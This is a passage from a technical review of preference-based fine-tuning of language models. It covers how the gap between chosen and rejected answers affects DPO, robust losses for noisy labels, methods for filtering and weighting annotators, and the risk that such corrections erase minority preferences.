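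This result supports moderate margins only in comparison with an extreme one. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 95% of a model's answers fall between the two points that Xiao and colleagues recommend. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and with 200 samples these would be about 5.5 standard deviations apart. Adding samples under that method brought no lasting improvement and often made the models worse. Pairs with the widest gap also had the lowest training loss, which the researchers take as a possible sign of overfitting.

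In practice, they reject the worst of five random answers and choose the best of a much larger number. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, but on average it lies only 1.2 below. The exact position of the rejected answer may therefore matter less than avoiding extremely bad ones. With 400 samples per prompt, the rule gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% in the team's own run of the usual method. An earlier team had reported 48.2% using the usual method with only five samples.

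The margins in *AIR* are harder to interpret, because a gap of at least four points on a scale from 0 to 9 forces the rejected answer down to 5 or lower. The drop for large margins may be due as much to bad answers as to the gap. *AIR* also compared pairs with similar margins but different overall quality. Training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. When *AIR* added its rules one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs, selecting for moderate margins raised the average by 0.45 points, and selecting for higher scores raised it by another 1.36.

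Huang and colleagues conclude that larger gaps are better, although on SysBench a gap of two requirements did as well as a gap of three or more, and only a gap of one was clearly worse. On their second benchmark, the widest gaps had a small lead. The researchers suggest that an AI judge's mistake about a single requirement can reverse the order of a close pair but seldom reverses the order of a wide one.

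These designs use "contrast" in different senses. CLAIR's measures count shared words, while Xiao, He, Pan and their colleagues measure a margin in overall quality. Only Huang and colleagues count the behaviours on which two answers differ, which is close to contrast as defined earlier. The recommendations therefore conflict less than they seem to. For example, the two medicine answers differ in only two words, but they have a large quality margin and contrast fully in their advice. CLAIR pairs may also combine similar wording with a wide margin, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that the revisions may be "vastly better" than Llama's answers.

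### Whether the chosen answer matters more than the gap

Pan and colleagues argue that researchers have overestimated the importance of the gap between the two answers in a pair. For each prompt, they used a reward model to rank five answers from different sources as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied one answer in the pair at a time and trained the Tülu model with DPO. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, averaged over three runs, with 12.7% as the starting point.

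| Chosen and rejected | UltraFeedback, 41,633 prompts | Open Assistant 2, 4,603 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best and low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best and medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best and high | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High and worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium and worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low and worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the worst rejected answers with high-ranking ones lowered the score by only 2.9 points, while replacing the best chosen answers with low-ranking ones lowered it by 10.7. Both changes narrow the gap between chosen and rejected answers, but the small drop from the first shows that a narrower gap does little damage by itself.

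A further experiment separates the effect of answer quality from that of the gap more carefully. When both answers in a pair were better by 2 to 3 points on the reward model's scale, with the gap almost unchanged, win rates rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen answers stayed the same, widening the gap by 1.6 points raised win rates by only 1.4 points, and widening it by 3.2 raised them by only 0.8. The paper also attributes gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points to wider gaps in a comparison that supposedly holds the quality of chosen answers constant. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because the chosen answers in the wide-gap sets scored higher.

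Xiao and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They also kept the chosen answer fixed, at two standard deviations above the mean, but performance was 13.5 points lower with a narrow gap. Both results could be explained if widening a gap adds little once it is wide enough to learn from. The two answers in each of Xiao and colleagues' narrow pairs came from the same model and were both among its better ones. With similarly narrow pairs, the training loss hardly fell, which suggests that the model couldn't tell the answers apart. Pan and colleagues' answers came from several models, so even the pairs with small gaps probably had differences that the model could detect.

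### Whether weak answers can teach a stronger model

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers set a "knowledge ceiling" on what DPO can achieve, but the delta learning hypothesis implies that there is no such ceiling. Their formula for the DPO optimum, given earlier, favours the hypothesis.

Suppose that a single number measures the quality of an answer, and that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every source. The chosen answers average 5, the rejected ones 4, and the reference model's answers 6. The ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution is then proportional to $e^q$ for an answer of quality $q$. Raising this ratio to the power $1/\beta$ and multiplying by the reference distribution gives another normal distribution, with the average

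$$\mu_{\text{DPO}} = \mu_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\beta}$$

With a beta of 1, the optimum is 7, which is better than the average of all three sources. The quality of the chosen answers affects the optimum only through the gap. Pan and colleagues support their ceiling with the special case in which beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model. The optimum then equals the distribution of chosen answers. If beta is 0.1 and the rejected answers still come from the reference model, the formula gives an optimum far beyond the chosen answers.

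Won and colleagues use the same relationship in reverse to find the ideal rejected answers. They assume that the chosen answers come from the reference model and ask which rejected ones would lead DPO to a given target policy $\pi^*$:

$$\log \pi_l(y\mid x) = (1+\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \beta \log \pi^*(y\mid x) + \text{constant}$$

To raise the average quality from 6 to 8 at a beta of 0.1, the rejected answers in the example should average 5.8. The answer labelled as chosen would then be better in only 56% of pairs. On this account, the right gap depends on beta and on how far developers want to move the model, so neither the widest nor the narrowest gap is always best. But the calculation applies only when training reaches its optimum, and short runs on limited data don't reach it. Won and colleagues confirmed that DPO finds the target in a synthetic setting with few possible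 outputs.

The formula also assumes that what makes an answer of quality 5 better than one of quality 4 would also make an answer of quality 7 better than one of quality 6, which is often false. If the weaker model's answers are worse because of arithmetic slips that the model in training rarely makes, it has little to learn from avoiding them. Training on the pairs may still improve its answers if the weaker model's main fault is skipping steps in explanations.

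Some of the experiments above fit the delta learning hypothesis. Models weaker than Llama wrote most of the chosen answers in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' off-policy dataset. On the August test, fine-tuning on those answers improved Llama by an average of 0.42 points, while DPO on the pairs improved it by 2.85 and APO-down by 3.52. Llama evidently learned something from the rejected answers that it didn't learn by imitating the chosen ones. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, training on even low-ranking answers paired with the worst ones doubled the Tülu model's win rate on UltraFeedback prompts. This is weaker evidence, since Tülu's own answers may have been no better than the low-ranking ones. Training on the same kind of pair from Open Assistant 2 lowered Tülu's score on an instruction-following test from 74.3% to 66.5%.

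Geng and colleagues claim that weak answers can be enough to improve a model, and Pan and colleagues found that better answers work better. Both can be true, but they leave open whether the quality of the chosen answers limits how much the model can improve. Testing this would require chosen answers that are clearly worse than the model's own, paired with rejected answers at several sizes of gap, and a comparison with fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. The result matters most to developers of the strongest models, because they have no better model to revise their model's answers, as CLAIR requires, but can always find two weaker models to produce pairs.

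## Training with labels that conflict

Even carefully constructed pairs can get conflicting labels, and most training methods build in an assumption about why. Methods that discard, flip or correct labels treat the dissenting label as an error, while others treat it as a different person's view and try to keep it.

### Correcting for a known error rate

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed by mistake. As shown earlier, a true preference of 88% then appears as 65% when 30% of labels are wrong, and ordinary training fits the 65%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the DPO loss so that the errors cancel on average. Their loss combines the DPO loss for the label as recorded with the loss for the opposite label:

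$$\hat{\mathcal L}_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L_{\text{recorded}} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal L_{\text{opposite}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, let $\mathcal L_+$ be the DPO loss for the right label and $\mathcal L_-$ the loss for the wrong one. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is right, and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal L_+ - \varepsilon \mathcal L_-$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is wrong, and the two losses trade places. The average numerator is therefore

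$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal L_+ - \varepsilon \mathcal L_-\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal L_- - \varepsilon \mathcal L_+\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L_+$$

The terms in $\mathcal L_-$ cancel, and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves the loss for the right label.

Label smoothing, an older method that developers often use for the same purpose, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other: $(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal L_{\text{recorded}} + \varepsilon \mathcal L_{\text{opposite}}$. This moves the predicted preference toward 50%, while the corrected loss moves it away from 50%. If a share $q$ of the labels on a pair favours one answer, the corrected loss is lowest at a predicted preference of $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and the smoothed loss at $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon(1-q)$. The table applies both losses to the example with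 30% errors.

| Training | Predicted preference | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, no errors | 88% | 2.00 |
| Ordinary loss, 30% errors | 65% | 0.63 |
| Smoothed loss, 30% errors | 56% | 0.24 |
| Corrected loss, 30% errors | 88% | 2.00 |

Smoothing is useful because most pairs have only one label. Ordinary DPO keeps widening the score difference on such a pair throughout training, whereas smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ stops at a predicted preference of 70%. The corrected loss widens the difference more strongly than DPO, because its weight on each pair is the DPO weight plus a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.75 in this example. On a pair with one label the corrected loss has no minimum, so a model that memorises individual pairs can keep lowering it indefinitely. The label errors cancel only if the model learns features that many pairs share.

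Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on film reviews. GPT-2 Large continued reviews from their first 20 tokens, a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the team reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps on these labels, the corrected loss gave an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Uncorrected DPO reached 0.88 and the smoothed loss 0.83. These results are close to a best case, because the corrected loss is designed for exactly this kind of error and the team knew the error rate.

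Nobody knows the error rate in HH-RLHF, where the team set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses improved over the SFT model by 51% with the corrected loss, 46% with DPO and 39% with smoothing. The losses rank in the same order by the weight they give a pair when training starts (0.625, 0.5 and 0.4), so stronger training may explain some of the gain.

Correcting for label errors doesn't recover the information they destroy. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues show that their method needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The earlier calculation for nearly tied responses gave the same factor.

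### Looking for the wrong labels

People make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, so a single error rate describes the labels only crudely. In January 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to identify which labels in HH-RLHF were wrong, using the ten reward models described earlier, which had all trained on the same labels in different random orders. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

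The team sorted the pairs by this average and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths predicted held-out labels worse than chance, and models trained on either of the next two did about as well as chance. When the team flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, those pairs became useful training data.

The full training runs either flipped the labels of the tenth of pairs with the lowest averages or used label smoothing to soften the labels of every pair with a negative average. GPT-4 then compared the resulting chatbots with one trained on the original labels. The chatbot trained on flipped labels won 66% of comparisons on harmful prompts and lost 10%, but on ordinary requests for help it won 20% and lost 20%.

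The reward models trained on flipped or softened labels predicted the original held-out labels less accurately than ordinary ones did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the held-out labels, which ordinary models had learned to reproduce. But accuracy would also have fallen if the flipped labels had been sincere preferences. Because ten models trained on the same labels all learn what the majority prefers, their votes are not independent and will tend to go against a minority, even when its labels are sincere.

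SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper on optimal transport, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts. It works on single responses, each labelled good or bad. A frozen language model turns every prompt and response into an embedding $z_i$, and the reward model predicts a score $\hat r_i$. The method then calculates what it would cost to match the label $r_i$ of one example with the prediction for another:

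$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

The first term is small when the two texts are similar, and the second, an ordinary classification loss, is small when the label fits the prediction. Optimal transport matches all the labels with predictions in the way that gives the lowest total. SelectiveRM has to match only a share $\kappa$ of them, so it leaves out those that would add the most to the total. The reward model takes a training step on the matched labels, and the process repeats with its new predictions.

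Suppose a batch contains ten similar answers, eight labelled "good" and two labelled "bad", and the model currently predicts that all ten are good. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the solution with the lowest loss leaves out the two "bad" labels.

Pan and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in three datasets and measured the mean squared error on unaltered test labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
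|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best competing method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without text similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving out labels that are implausible under the model, since the method did nearly as well without comparing the texts. Training policies on its rewards also raised the share of safe answers to jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, from 72.7% to 74.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 95.3% to 96.5% for Llama-2-7B. The paper argues that real errors depend on the text, but in its tests the rate at which labels were reversed depended only on whether a label was good or bad. It also acknowledges that the method could fail when errors follow a consistent pattern.

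### Why 38.97% is only an estimate

To set $\kappa$, developers need to know what share of the labels is wrong. Pan and colleagues estimate it with Cleanlab, the tool that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. In HH-RLHF it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 responses, or 38.97%. A developer who took this figure literally would discard that much of the dataset, but Pan and colleagues don't check the flagged labels against new human judgements, and they don't test SelectiveRM on HH-RLHF.

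A good response can lose to a better one, as explained earlier, and this could account for the whole figure. Suppose every annotator correctly picks the better of two responses, the two are independent in quality, and a perfect classifier calls a response good if it is above the median. In a quarter of pairs both responses are below the median, so the classifier calls the preferred one bad. In another quarter both are above it, so the classifier calls the rejected one good. The classifier therefore disagrees with one of the two labels in half the pairs, or 25% of all labels, even though the annotators made no mistakes. Responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, which raises the share. If quality is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.77 within pairs, the classifier disagrees with 39% of the labels.

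The other estimates fit this explanation, because they are low for the three datasets labeled by rating individual responses and high for the two labeled by comparing responses.

### Estimating which annotators are reliable

When several people label each pair, developers can also look for unreliable annotators. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this with reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO) in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. The method rates annotators by how well they agree with others, not by whether they repeat their own labels.

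RGPO assumes that each pair has one true preference, which may be for the first answer, for the second or a tie. For annotator $j$, a table $C^{(j)}$ holds the probability of each label given each possible truth. The method alternates between two calculations. Using the current tables, it finds how probable each truth $t$ is for pair $i$:

$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

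Here $\pi_t$ is how common the true label $t$ is in the dataset, and $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s label. The method then uses these probabilities to re-estimate how often each annotator gives each label under each true label. An annotator who often disagrees with the probable true label gets a lower estimated accuracy and has less influence in the next round. Once the estimates stop changing, an annotator's reliability is the average probability that they give the correct label.

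RGPO then takes the most probable truth as the label and drops the pairs where that is a tie. It trains on the rest with DPO or a similar loss and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. If $P$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer, leaving out ties, the weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\tanh\big(1-H(P)\big)\Big), \qquad H(P) = -P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

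With a scaling coefficient of 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51. An evenly split pair gets 0.50, so it still has more than half the influence of a unanimous pair unless the method has classed it as a tie.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, where 227 people labelled 10,461 pairs. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

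| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pooled labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The reliability estimates account for most of the gain. They also changed which pairs the model was trained on, because RGPO classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for pooled labels. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlpacaEval rose by about one point and Arena-Hard fell by about one. The largest gain was on HelpSteer2, where RGPO raised Llama's Arena-Hard score after SimPO from 6.1% to 26.1%. Llama scored 36.9% before any of this training, so RGPO only made the drop smaller.

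HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators. The team treated the labels at each position in the lists as one person's work, so the reliability scores for this dataset may not describe any actual annotator.

### How correction can erase a minority

Suppose ten annotators label the same 300 pairs of answers. In 200 pairs, one answer contains an obvious error and everyone picks the other. In the remaining 100, both answers are correct, but one is short and the other is long. Seven annotators always prefer the short answer and three always prefer the long one. Nobody makes a mistake, and everyone would give the same labels again a week later.

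If RGPO starts from the majority vote, it takes the short answer as the truth in all 100 disputed pairs. The seven annotators match the inferred truth every time, so their reliability is 1. The other three match it in 200 of 300 pairs, so theirs is 0.67, ignoring ties. The three annotators' share of the vote on the disputed pairs falls from 30% to 22%. The annotators therefore appear to agree more, which raises the weight on those pairs from 0.56 to 0.62. All 100 pairs enter training with the short answer as the chosen answer.

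If the annotators had labelled only the disputed pairs, the three would have a reliability of zero, because they always pick the "wrong" answer. RGPO would count each of their votes as evidence for the answer they rejected, treat the pairs as unanimous, and give those pairs the full weight of 0.88.

The other corrections can do the same. If a developer treats the 30% of dissenting labels as the error rate, robust DPO gives a corrected preference of $(0.7-0.3)/(1-0.6) = 1$, which turns a 70% majority into unanimity. SelectiveRM with $\kappa = 0.7$ could meet its quota by leaving out all three dissenters' labels.

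If developers leave the labels alone, a reward model fitted to the pooled labels retains the 70–30 split, but a policy trained on it at a low beta will still give the short answer almost every time. To serve the minority, developers have to keep its labels and also change what the policy optimises.

### Keeping more than one preference

Add a medium-length answer to the example, and suppose the two groups value the three answers as follows.

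| Answer | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Long | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. For the short answer, it would predict 2 for most people and 0 for the rest. Developers can train the policy on the average score, which favours the short answer, or on a low percentile, which favours the medium answer because nobody dislikes it.

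The spread of score differences across people is hard to learn from comparisons. If the differences between two answers' scores follow a normal distribution and 70% of people prefer one answer, the average difference is 0.52 times the standard deviation. A small average difference with a small spread therefore fits the labels as well as a large difference with a proportionally larger spread. Comparisons with other answers can narrow down the spread, but only under assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

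Another approach trains a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group $g$ and then improves the policy for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

The 2024 method MaxMin-RLHF is named after this kind of objective. In the table, the objective selects the medium answer or an equal mixture of short and long ones. But the scores of separate Bradley–Terry models have no common zero point. Adding 3 to all of the minority's scores changes none of its preferences, yet the majority would then have the lower score for every answer, so the objective would select the majority's favorite, the short one. Developers therefore need to set a common zero point, such as each group's score for the reference model's answer. They also need to decide who counts as a group, because the objective protects a group with 1% of users as much as one with the other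 99%.

Personalisation gives the reward model information about the user, so that the majority who prefer short answers and the minority who prefer long ones each get what they want. This works well for length or tone, but less well when a preference conflicts with a standard. For example, some users might prefer to hear that they can stop taking their blood pressure medicine, but developers shouldn't personalise that advice.

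### Several acceptable answers

Making people choose between two responses can exaggerate conflict, because two people who would accept either response may still pick different ones. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Hidden Consensus* by asking people in Malaysia to judge separately whether each response was acceptable. For example, a question about the year of the country's independence could be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

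Chua and colleagues drew topics from Malaysian forums and social media and had three language models answer each prompt. Twenty participants judged the answers to 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and gave a short reason for each judgement. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. The researchers conclude that choosing a single winner discards answers that people support. They add that MaxMin-RLHF and personalised training don't necessarily prevent this, because a method can model diverse preferences and still select one answer per prompt.

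The 79% alone doesn't establish that people shared reasons for accepting several answers. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each participant had accepted each response independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have at least two responses with majority support.

The paper also reports that choosing one winner for each prompt makes response A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C, although B received more acceptances overall. On 44 prompts, responses tied for first place. If all three responses were equally popular and ties went to the one listed first, A would win about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19, so much of A's lead may come from the rule for breaking ties.

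The participants' written reasons are more informative. When the question was whether to use Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate communication, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national language and workplace norms. Choosing between the answers would force those two to reject one they found reasonable. The study didn't train a reward model, so it doesn't measure how much this affects a chatbot.

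### Telling preferences from guesses

Methods that keep minority labels can also keep labels that express no preference, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, some annotators answer without having a view. A worst-off-group objective is especially vulnerable. If one group consists of people who guess, its reward model will score all answers about equally, so no policy can improve that group's score over the reference model's. The worst-off group's gain can then never rise above zero, and the objective does not reward better answers for the other groups.

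Repeating a small sample of labels, as described earlier, is enough to distinguish guesses from firm preferences. Suppose 30% of labels favour the long answer. When labellers repeat 20 judgements, all 20 would match the originals if a minority consistently prefers the long answer, but only about 12 would match if everyone prefers the short answer and makes random errors.

Developers could also use self-consistency in place of RGPO's reliability score. In the example with ten annotators, all ten would then count equally and the split would stay at 70–30. But dropping inconsistent annotators can change the result, as the disputed figure of 18.6% of harm judgements suggested. Repeated judgements also don't reveal errors that people make consistently. Someone who trusts an invented source today will probably trust it next week, so developers need to check facts separately before they treat a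 stable preference as a value.

The methods differ widely in how many labels they need. The table compares them for 10,000 pairs.

| Approach | Labels |
|---|---|
| Smoothing, flipping, discarding or robust DPO | 10,000 |
| The same, with 5% of labels repeated | 10,500 |
| Separate reward models for two groups, recruited by group | 20,000 |
| The same, when annotators are recruited at random and 30% belong to the smaller group | 33,300 |
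| RGPO with four annotators per pair | 40,000 |

Having several people label every pair is an inefficient way to reduce random errors. If each person has an error rate of 20%, a majority vote among three people is wrong 10.4% of the time. By the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues, it takes about 1.6 of these majority-vote pairs, or 4.8 labels, to match one pair with a clean label. With a single label per pair, it takes only 2.8 labels. Extra annotators are worth paying for mainly when developers want to know whether people disagree.

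Personalisation requires more comparisons as the number of users grows. If someone who prefers short answers picks them 80% of the time, the majority choice in five comparisons matches that preference 94% of the time. At five comparisons each, a million users would have to make five million comparisons to establish their preferences about length alone, although they could do so while using the product.
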